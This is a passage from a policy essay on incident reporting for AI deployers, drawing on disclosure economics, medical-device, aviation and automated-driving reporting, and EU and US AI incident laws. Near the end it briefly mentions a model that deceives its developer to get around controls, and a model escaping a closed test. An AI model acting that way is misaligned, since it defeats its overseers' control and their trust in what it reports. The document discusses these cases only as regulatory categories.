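| 1% to 5% | 3% | Hospitals at 1% and 2% |
| 3% to 5% | 4% | Hospitals at 3% |
| 4% and 5% | 4.5% | Hospitals at 4% |
| 5% | 5% | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI systems, regulators would hardly need to require reports. But it depends on five premises:

1. Each hospital knows its own miss rate, and readers know that it does.
2. A hospital can stay silent but cannot lie, because readers can check what it publishes or because the penalty for lying is high enough.
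3. Publishing costs nothing.
4. Every hospital wants readers to think its miss rate is as low as possible.
5. Readers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

The fourth premise is the most likely to hold, although a hospital suing its supplier might want the tool to look bad. The third is false for deployers, and even a modest cost of publishing can stop the process early. Publishing improves readers' estimates of the hospital at 4% by only half a percentage point. If that improvement is worth less to the hospital than the cost of publishing, it will stay silent, and readers can't distinguish it from the hospital at 5%.

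### When readers cannot tell who measured

The first premise also fails. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines what happens when some companies have no information to disclose and outsiders can't tell which ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 hospitals, 200 at each miss rate, and half of each group has measured its rate. The 500 that have not measured must stay silent, and their average rate is 3%. Of those that have measured, the 300 with rates of 1%, 2% and 3% publish, while the 200 with rates of 4% and 5% stay silent. Readers then see 700 silent hospitals with an average rate of

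(500 × 3% + 200 × 4.5%)/700 ≈ 3.4%

Unravelling stops here because a hospital at 4% would look worse if it published, and one at 5% can pass for a hospital at 3.4% by staying silent. Even readers who reason perfectly can't tell which silent hospitals are hiding a bad result, because most of them really have nothing to report. Having nothing to report is a believable excuse in practice, since many US hospitals have never tested their predictive models on their own data.

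This protects hospitals that choose not to measure. A hospital that expects good results still gains from measuring, since it can publish them. One that expects bad results would stay silent whether or not it measured, so measuring costs money without helping its reputation. Measuring also creates a file that a patient's lawyer can demand.

A law that required hospitals to publish whatever they had measured could discourage measurement, because hospitals could then lawfully stay silent only by not measuring. Requiring every hospital to measure, by a set method and date, would prevent this. A weaker law could require each hospital only to certify whether it had measured. Readers could then distinguish the 500 hospitals that had no figures from the 200 that had figures but withheld them.

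Experiments cast doubt on the fifth premise, that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had pairs of people play a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the other player or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high guess. In theory, the first player should show every number above 1, and the guesser should treat silence as a 1.

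Players showed high numbers but often hid low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high when they saw no number. The players who hid numbers had, on average, predicted the guessers' behaviour correctly. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been. In this game, guessers had no reason to think that the other player lacked information, so Dye's explanation can't account for their mistakes.

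Something similar seems to happen in real markets. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), studied films that studios released without showing them to critics. These films earned 10% to 30% more in the United States than other films of similar quality, which suggests that some cinemagoers did not take the lack of reviews as a warning. A hospital's purchasing department is probably more careful than a cinemagoer, but the hospital may never learn how many patients its AI tool missed, whereas a cinemagoer finds out the same evening whether the film was bad.

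### A simple reporting rule

If silence doesn't reliably hurt a company, penalties have to do more of the work. A company that cares only about money will report a failure when

cost of disclosure < chance of exposure × penalty

The cost of disclosure includes legal advice, staff time and lost business. The chance of exposure is the probability that someone else reveals the failure if the company doesn't. Suppose disclosure costs $220,000 and the chance of exposure is 5%. The company will then report only if the penalty exceeds $4.4 million ($220,000 divided by 0.05).

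The rule slightly overstates the necessary penalty if exposure would bring the same lost business and legal bills as disclosure, because a silent company then risks losing the $220,000 as well as paying the penalty. In that case, the penalty must exceed $220,000 × 0.95/0.05, or about $4.2 million.

The Kansas hospital paid $250,000 to settle over its security attestation. The prospect of paying that much would persuade the company in this example only if the chance of exposure were above 88%.

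Raising the chance of exposure works as well as raising the penalty. If the chance rose from 5% to 20%, the necessary penalty would fall from $4.4 million to $1.1 million. This is often the better approach, because a small clinic can't pay $4.4 million, and raising a penalty beyond everything a company owns doesn't deter it further. Courts may also hesitate to impose a very large fine for a missing report.

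The rule leaves out conscience and fear of personal disgrace, which make some companies more honest than it predicts. It also assumes that the company has a duty to report. Without one, a company may face no penalty for silence, and the law applies only to companies that publish something false.

### Penalties for false statements

An insurer can punish a false statement by refusing to pay when the customer most needs the money. In 2022 Travelers insured International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, against cyberattacks. The manufacturer's chief executive had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. In May attackers installed ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy, alleging that its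 investigation found multi-factor authentication only on the company's firewall and not on its servers.

The case ended quickly in August 2022, when both sides agreed to cancel the policy as though it had never existed. The manufacturer therefore lost that cover for the attack, and the case ended without a court ruling on whether the statement was false.

The penalty in such a case grows with the customer's loss, and the insurer has a strong reason to investigate after a large claim. A deployer that falsely told its insurer that nurses checked every triage rating could lose its cover in the same way. But an insurer has less reason to check customers who never make a claim. It also has little reason to ask about risks it doesn't cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Where insurers use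 them, deployers lose this incentive to report truthfully.

Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. This partly closes the gap Dye identified, because a contractor that avoids checking its own statement can still be liable.

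Several cases involve numerical scores like those an AI deployer might certify. Defence contractors grade their own computer security on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Department of Justice, a contractor called MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's case. With a penalty of that size, the company in the illustrative calculation would report if it put the chance of exposure above about 5%.

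In September 2025 Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles contracts for the university, agreed to pay $875,000 over similar allegations. The government alleged that the university's security score of 98 described a fictitious computing environment, not any system it used for the defence work. An AI deployer could similarly certify a tidy test set-up instead of the system its customers use.

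Since November 2025, new defence contracts can also require a senior official to affirm every year that the company still meets its security requirements, which adds to the statements that could prove false. The law relies on whistleblowers to expose false statements, but in September 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that the provisions letting private people sue on the government's behalf were unconstitutional. The government appealed. Without those provisions, false statements would be less likely to be exposed, because both the Kansas and MORSECORP cases began with insiders.

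The Act would not cover most AI deployers' public statements, because it requires a connection to government money. An error rate is also harder to prove false than a claim about a security control. Investigators can check whether a server requires a second proof of identity, but to show that a hospital's reported 2% error rate should have been 4%, they may have to reconstruct a year of patient records.

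Since January 2026, California's privacy rules have required businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including in automated systems that make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. A named executive who is directly responsible for the assessments must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried them out and that the information it submits is true. Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison.

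Businesses have until 1 April 2028 to submit these attestations for assessments from 2026 and 2027, so nobody has yet had to sign one and there is no record of enforcement to judge. The executive attests that the assessments took place, not that the risks were low or that the system worked. As with Medicare's AI checklist, an executive could truthfully sign after an assessment that found serious problems. The business submits only summary information unless the privacy agency or the state's attorney general asks for the full assessment.

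### Safe harbours for candid reports

Lawmakers can also encourage reports by making them cheaper. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some penalties or lawsuits if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting a fault promptly. Aviation has such protections for people who report their own mistakes. If a safe harbour halved the $220,000 cost of disclosure, the penalty needed to deter silence at a 5% chance of exposure would fall from $4.4 million to $2.2 million.

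The objection to immunity is that it can also make carelessness cheaper. Suppose a fault in the triage tool has a 20% chance of causing $2 million of harm, and the hospital could prevent that harm for $300,000. If the hospital would certainly have to compensate the patients, doing nothing would cost it $400,000 on average, which is more than prevention costs. If reporting the harm excuses it from compensation, it can save the $300,000 and report the harm if it occurs, and the injured patients would receive nothing.

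But if patients would discover the fault only one time in 20, the hospital would pay an average of just $20,000 in compensation even without a safe harbour. Immunity would therefore remove only the small financial incentive it has to prevent the harm, and its report would warn other hospitals. The more likely a fault is to be exposed without a report, the more immunity weakens the incentive to prevent it.

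The False Claims Act makes a similar distinction. If a company reports its own violation within 30 days of learning about it and cooperates fully, a court can reduce the damages from three times the government's loss to two times. The company must report before any legal action begins and before it knows of an investigation. MORSECORP would not have qualified, because it corrected its score only after a subpoena.

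Texas gives developers and deployers more protection. Under its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through testing or feedback from others. Companies also have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. These protections encourage the measurement that Dye's companies had reason to avoid. But a company that finds and fixes a violation doesn't have to publish what it found, so other users of the same system may not learn about it.

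A narrower safe harbour could stop courts from using the report itself as evidence while letting injured patients sue for compensation on the basis of medical records and witnesses. The hospital would still have much of its reason to stay silent, because patients could learn from a public report that they have a claim. Suppose a report would lead to $2 million in compensation. With a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $38 million before the hospital would report. With a 50% chance, the penalty would only have to exceed $2 million.

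## Incident reporting in medicine, aviation and automated driving

US hospitals have the narrower kind of safe harbour. If a patient sues over a faulty medical device, federal law keeps the hospital's report out of evidence unless the hospital knew the report contained false information. Yet hospitals file only about one in 200 of the device reports the government receives. Aviation regulators, by contrast, trust airlines' records enough to use them when deciding how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from the nearest airport.

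### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required device manufacturers to report malfunctions, injuries and deaths since 1984. Hospitals had no such duty and rarely reported anything, according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting*, a review by Congress's audit agency. Congress extended the duty to them in 1990, but in a weaker form. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who has to report what:

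| Event | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Death | To FDA, within 30 days | To FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days |
| Serious injury | To FDA, within 30 days | To the manufacturer, within 10 working days |
| Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | To FDA, within 30 days | No duty |

A manufacturer has only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

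Suppose the triage tool counts as a medical device and sends a woman with a heart attack to the waiting room. If she dies, the hospital has to report the death to the FDA. If she survives with serious injuries, the hospital has to tell only the developer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. If a nurse spots the mistake in time, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone.

The FDA therefore gets most of its information from the companies whose products failed. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* (Mishali, Sheffer and Negev, 2026) compares Israel's reports with American ones. Manufacturers file 96.5% of the American reports, distributors 2.2% and health facilities about 0.5%. Most of the rest are voluntary. Hospitals contribute more than the 0.5% suggests, because some of the manufacturers' reports must have started with a hospital reporting an injury.

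But hospitals also leave many incidents unreported. In late 2015, FDA inspected 17 hospitals, and 12 had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*. FDA had picked hospitals with known safety problems, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Massachusetts General Hospital reported two deaths 10 and 18 months late. Huntington Memorial Hospital in California never reported the death of a patient whose infection probably came from a contaminated endoscope, although its own tests had linked the case to 14 others. FDA found that hospital staff often didn't know they had to report. It published the violations and took no further action. The law firm King & Spalding quotes the agency's head of devices as admitting that FDA "has not enforced" the reporting rules for hospitals in the past.

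Staff who see a medical device cause harm often don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys.

Hospitals report far more when the FDA works with them directly. The agency set up MedSun, a network of more than 350 health facilities, to overcome under-reporting. Its members filed about 7.5 reports per hospital per year, according to GAO. Before MedSun, the FDA had received 0.045 reports per hospital, or one for every 22 hospitals. MedSun members were probably more willing to report than most hospitals, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

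Hospital reports are worth collecting because they differ from manufacturers' reports. According to *Understanding Variation Among Medical Device Reporting Sources*, hospitals and similar facilities indicated a problem with the product in 56.7% of their reports between 2005 and 2022, compared with 29.2% for manufacturers. The gap doesn't show which group is right, because manufacturers have a motive to blame something else but also get to examine the device, and the two groups report on different kinds of products. Still, a database filled almost entirely by manufacturers gives a different picture of why devices fail than one with more hospital reports would.

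Manufacturers also often report late. In The BMJ, Alexander Everhart and colleagues analysed 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days and about 14%, or 600,000, arrived late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. The larger figure in BMJ Group's *Over 1.2 million medical device side-effect reports not submitted within legal timeframe* includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

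Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of the late reports. The FDA had been receiving a steady flow of punctual reports about it, then received all the late ones in the month the company issued a recall. Anyone watching the database for early signs of trouble would have been reassured until it was too late for a warning to help. Everhart and colleagues could not tell whether manufacturers were hiding problems or taking time to verify them.

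Hospitals also report late. *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (Mishali, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals and other facilities took 46 days on average to report deaths, and manufacturers took 80.

Even complete and punctual reports wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody has to report how often a device is used. FDA acknowledges in its *Device Adverse Event Overview* that it can't determine from these reports alone how common a problem is. For example, FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The AI may have made the device more dangerous, but the count would also have risen if more surgeons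 had started using the device or become suspicious of it.

### Reports and recalls of AI devices

AI makes all these weaknesses worse. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports that FDA received between 2010 and 2023. It states that more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The paper's breakdown by product type suggests that 98% is too high, since the four types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports, including one that identifies microbes from patients' samples and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone.

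Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting, so the products may not be the worst. By contrast, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found no reports for 655 of 691 AI devices.

The reports that do exist leave out much of what an investigator would need:

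| Missing information | AI devices | Devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location matters more for an AI system than for a scalpel, because the same system can work well in one hospital and badly in another, as the sepsis model did.

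The categories are unreliable too. Two of the 943 reports describe deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but one report stated that the death was unrelated to the device and the other did not indicate that the device was involved. In another case, a heart scan result was falsely negative and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury and then traced the mistake to a human analyst instead of the software.

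More fundamentally, the form covers single events, but many AI failures, such as poor calibration, only show up across a group. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 are ill, the model is overestimating the risk, but no individual case shows it. Babic and colleagues also imagine a triage product so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Nobody would think of reporting that as a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor FDA would find out. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send FDA quarterly updates on how their products perform and whether the conditions of use have changed.

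Reports do have some connection with recalls. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 AI devices with reported events (39%) and 26 of the other 655 (4%). Recalls may have prompted some of the reports, as with the glucose monitor whose late reports arrived with its recall.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined a larger group of 903 AI devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. They searched FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found nothing in either, so the recall itself was the only public record of the problem.

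Among devices with a known clinical study, 2.6% were later recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. This difference mostly disappears when Ren and colleagues allow for other differences between devices, which weakens it as an argument for testing before release. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty around each figure is far larger than the gap between them. The most common problem they found among recalled devices concerned how people used the product, which a developer's tests of the software might never reveal.

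FDA can order a medical device recall but has not done so since 1992. Manufacturers started all 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and had found the problem themselves in 96% of cases, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). FDA receives 2 to 4 million reports a year, and its officials told GAO that they lack the staff for some oversight work. In 2023, an inspector visiting a factory learned that a warming blanket had burned patients and that the manufacturer had never reported the burns. The recall came in December 2024.

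MedTech Dive reports that when FDA asked for views on monitoring AI devices in use, hospitals and doctors said manufacturers should do it, partly because small hospitals can't afford to, while manufacturers opposed new general requirements. Both groups want someone else to pay, as we would expect if the evidence is a public good. In March 2026 FDA launched a single database for reports on all its products, with device reports due to be added in May. The database should make reports easier to search, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that it doesn't change what companies have to submit.

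### Aircraft faults and engine shutdowns

In aviation, the operator's reports are important. A US airline must report serious faults, such as a fire in flight or a brake failure, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within about four days. The manufacturer must also report within 24 hours of determining that a defect in its product led to a listed dangerous event. It can skip the report if it knows that someone else has already filed one, so the FAA doesn't always get two accounts, but neither company can assume that the other won't report.

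The engine shutdown rate is the best example of an operating record used as safety evidence. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, measured at the speed the aircraft could fly on one engine. That ruled out the most direct routes across oceans. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, for aircraft and airlines with good enough records. These flights are called ETOPS, for extended operations.

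The measure is simple:

shutdown rate = engine shutdowns in flight / engine hours × 1,000

An aircraft with two engines accumulates two engine hours for every hour it flies. Each airline calculates its rate over the past 12 months, and manufacturers track the rate for the whole world's fleet. The limits get stricter as the permitted distance grows (leaving aside a special rule for the North Pacific):

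| Permitted flying time from an airport | Airline's limit | World fleet's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05, or 0.02 once airlines have made the required fixes |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Suppose an airline has 20 twin-engine aircraft that may fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. Each flies 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 160,000 engine hours. Four engine shutdowns in a year give a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine hours, which is acceptable. A fifth raises the rate to 0.031, and the airline must look for common causes across its operations and send the FAA a report within 30 days.

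The limits are this low because an aircraft that loses one engine depends on the other to reach an airport. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of two engines shuts down during a ten-hour flight is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or one in 2,500. If the aircraft then needs three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine fails on the way is 3 × 0.00002. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 42 million flights. At a rate of 0.05, it would be about one in 7 million, because the risk grows with the square of the rate.

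This calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, and sometimes they don't. After a maintenance mistake in 2001, an Air Transat aircraft leaked fuel, lost both engines over the Atlantic and glided to the Azores. Because engine failures can share a cause, ETOPS rules restrict having the same mechanic work on the same system in both engines during one visit, and an airline that exceeds its limit has to look for shared causes.

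A small airline can exceed the limit through bad luck. With two aircraft and 16,000 engine hours, a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.06, above every limit in the table. Exceeding the limit therefore triggers an investigation, not an automatic ban, and the world fleet's record matters more for judging the engine. An aircraft that relies on past service for its approval normally needs 250,000 engine hours across the world fleet. By the rule of three, that many hours without a shutdown would put the true rate below 0.012, which is low enough to support 180 minutes but not quite low enough for longer times.

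Manufacturers can also win approval without an operating record. Boeing's 777 entered service in 1995 with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, based on its design and an extensive test programme. So even in aviation, approval can rest first on the developer's evidence, and airlines' operating records later show whether that evidence was right.

Several conditions made these records trustworthy. An engine shutdown is hard to miss, and the flight recorder captures it. Airlines already count engine hours because maintenance schedules depend on them. Thousands of engines of the same type fly under similar conditions, and the FAA approves changes to their design, so their records can be pooled. A crew can't protect the airline's figures by leaving a failing engine running, because the FAA also counts an engine whose thrust the crew can't control. Finally, a good record lets the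 airline fly shorter routes, which save fuel, and the FAA can withdraw that permission.

### Confidential reports from crews

Counting shutdowns doesn't reveal mistakes that cause no harm. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

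The FAA responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the scheme since 1976, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA has agreed not to fine pilots or suspend their licences over an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

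This carefully limited safe harbour protects an individual's licence but leaves the airline liable for any harm. It also shows that who receives a report can matter as much as the legal protection offered. Because the reports are voluntary, they can reveal a hazard but can't show how common it is.

Aviation's system can still fail when the developer knows something that the operator can't see. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning meant to tell 737 MAX pilots that two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft. It told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A sensor had been faulty on the previous day's flight too. Indonesian investigators found that because the warning was missing, the crew of that flight couldn't record it and the mechanics couldn't use it to help find the fault. The crew also left other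 alarming symptoms out of the aircraft's log, so the fault Boeing already knew about explains only part of the gap in the airline's record.

### Automated driving

The main US rule for cars is a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The same applies to advanced driver-assistance systems, which still need an attentive driver.

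A third amendment, in force since June 2025, made the order less demanding. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital or an airbag opens. Previously they had to report within one day and then send an update. Minor crashes of automated cars go into a monthly report, but only if the damage is likely to reach $1,000. Crashes with driver assistance no longer have to be reported merely because a vehicle needed towing. The longer deadline probably makes first reports more accurate. The other changes make it harder to compare crash counts from before and after June 2025.

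The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which makes comparisons with human drivers possible, and California collects mileage for some fleets. For most driver-assistance systems, the public has crash counts but no mileage to compare them with. NHTSA also warns that the counts depend on how companies learn about crashes. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it data will hear about crashes that another would learn of only if a customer complained, so better monitoring can make a company look worse.

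As with medical devices, some reports come late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The most serious known breach of the order involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

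Cruise staff had met officials the day after the crash and played them a video. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the staff meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise described what those officials may have missed. California's vehicle regulator said it learned of the dragging from another agency, though Cruise disputed this. The regulator suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

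Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. These sums were small for a company in which General Motors invested more than $10 billion, and losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road and recalled 950 of them to correct the software, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

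Cruise both built and operated the car, so no separate customer had a duty to report. The facts emerged because the car had recorded the incident on video and several agencies were asking questions. A company whose AI system records no video, and which answers to one regulator or none, would have been much less likely to be found out.

The order also misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases, recorded by cameras on its buses, in which Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. NHTSA was already investigating after an outsider's video showed similar behaviour in Atlanta, and Waymo issued a software recall in December.

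### What AI deployment lacks

| | Medical devices | Aviation | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reporting | On paper, but hospitals report little | Airlines and manufacturers both report | Often one company in both roles |
| Exposure data | None in the reports | Flights and engine hours | None in the order; some fleets publish miles |
| Protection of reporters | Hospital's report kept out of private lawsuits | Names removed; limited immunity for crews | Rewards for some whistleblowers, but no immunity |
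| Power to act | FDA can order recalls but rarely does | FAA can restrict routes or ground aircraft | NHTSA can order recalls; states can suspend permits |

An organisation that deploys a general AI system, such as the furniture retailer with its customer service agent, has few of aviation's advantages. The easiest one to gain is data on exposure, or how much the system is used. Software can count its own uses, so the retailer knows how many conversations its agent handled, whereas the FDA does not know how many times surgeons used a navigation system. A reporting form could require the number of uses and the version of the system that was running.

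Many AI failures are much harder to notice than an engine shutdown. A wrong answer about a refund triggers no alert, and the customer may never notice it. A reporting duty would work best if it began with unmistakable failures, such as an agent deleting a live database or making a payment above its limit. Other failures, such as a triage tool slowly getting worse at recognising heart attacks, will be noticed only if someone regularly checks a sample of cases.

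Double reporting also needs two parties that can see the failure. The retailer's supplier may have no right to keep the retailer's conversations, and a laboratory that uses its own agents internally has no separate customer. With medical devices, reporting has suffered because the second reporter has a formal duty but no training, no encouragement and little fear of enforcement. The experience of the MedSun hospitals suggests that this can be fixed, although a regulator had to recruit them.

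Staff who notice a problem with an AI system usually have no neutral body like NASA to report it to. They can tell their employer, which may not want to hear about it, or a regulator, which may punish the employer. The dismissals at OpenAI show that an employee's position can be uncertain even when the job includes talking to an outside evaluator. New laws on AI incidents address part of this problem, but a law that only protects whistleblowers from dismissal doesn't create a neutral body to remove names from reports and warn other users.

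Above all, most AI deployers lack a reward for a good record. An airline with reliable engines is allowed to fly shorter routes, while a hospital that counts its missed heart attacks creates a record that could embarrass it. A health regulator could copy the airline bargain by requiring a nurse to check every rating from a new triage tool at first. It could relax that requirement once the share of missed cases in hospitals' pooled records was below a set limit, and restore it if the share rose again.

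## Who must report AI incidents

Hospitals, airlines and robotaxi companies report incidents under rules for medical devices, aircraft and cars. Employers and furniture retailers usually have no such rules for their AI systems, so lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have written more general ones. As of 5 December 2026, none of the rules in the table requires a deployer to report an incident. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require it, but not before December 2027.

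| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer and developer | Deployer: immediately. Developer: 15 days, less in the worst cases | No, starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | Without undue delay | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
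| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | 72 hours | No, starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| US federal process | Developer | Immediately | Announced in October 2026, but no statute behind it |

### How a report will travel in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Suppose an employer in Lyon uses AI to screen job applications, and a recruiter notices that it keeps rejecting women who mention maternity leave.

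The European Commission's *Article 26* will require the employer to monitor the system in line with the developer's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed puts people at risk, it must stop using the system and tell the authorities and either the developer or the distributor. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

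A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlawful discrimination against the applicants would probably count as a breach of fundamental rights. Other cases may be less clear, and DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

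Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the developer must then make its own report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The deadline is 15 days after the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This is shortened to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of infrastructure.

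An employer that waited two weeks before calling the developer might therefore leave the developer one day to report. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance counts the 15 days from when the developer finds out, which would avoid this problem. The developer can also send an incomplete report and add to it while investigating.

This arrangement is stronger than the American one for medical devices, in which a hospital reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. The French authority would receive reports from both the employer and the developer, so it could notice if one of them failed to report. The employer's duty to warn of a risk also covers some near misses, because it applies before anyone is harmed.

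But none of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many deployers will have no duty to report even then. The retailer's customer service agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the retailer won't have to report if the agent pays out thousands of dollars by mistake. Banks already report major computer failures under a separate EU law. According to A&O Shearman, they will have to make an additional report under the AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory lending.

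### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has a separate rule for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the rule, which requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories, including OpenAI, agree to report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15.

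The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

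California's SB 53 also puts its duties on developers, unlike bills aimed at businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers (MultiState, 2025). Deployers may report incidents voluntarily through a channel that the state must provide for both developers and the public. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. A penalty of that size would not outweigh the loss if disclosing an incident cost a developer tens of millions in sales.

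New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines than California but define a reportable incident the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from an injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

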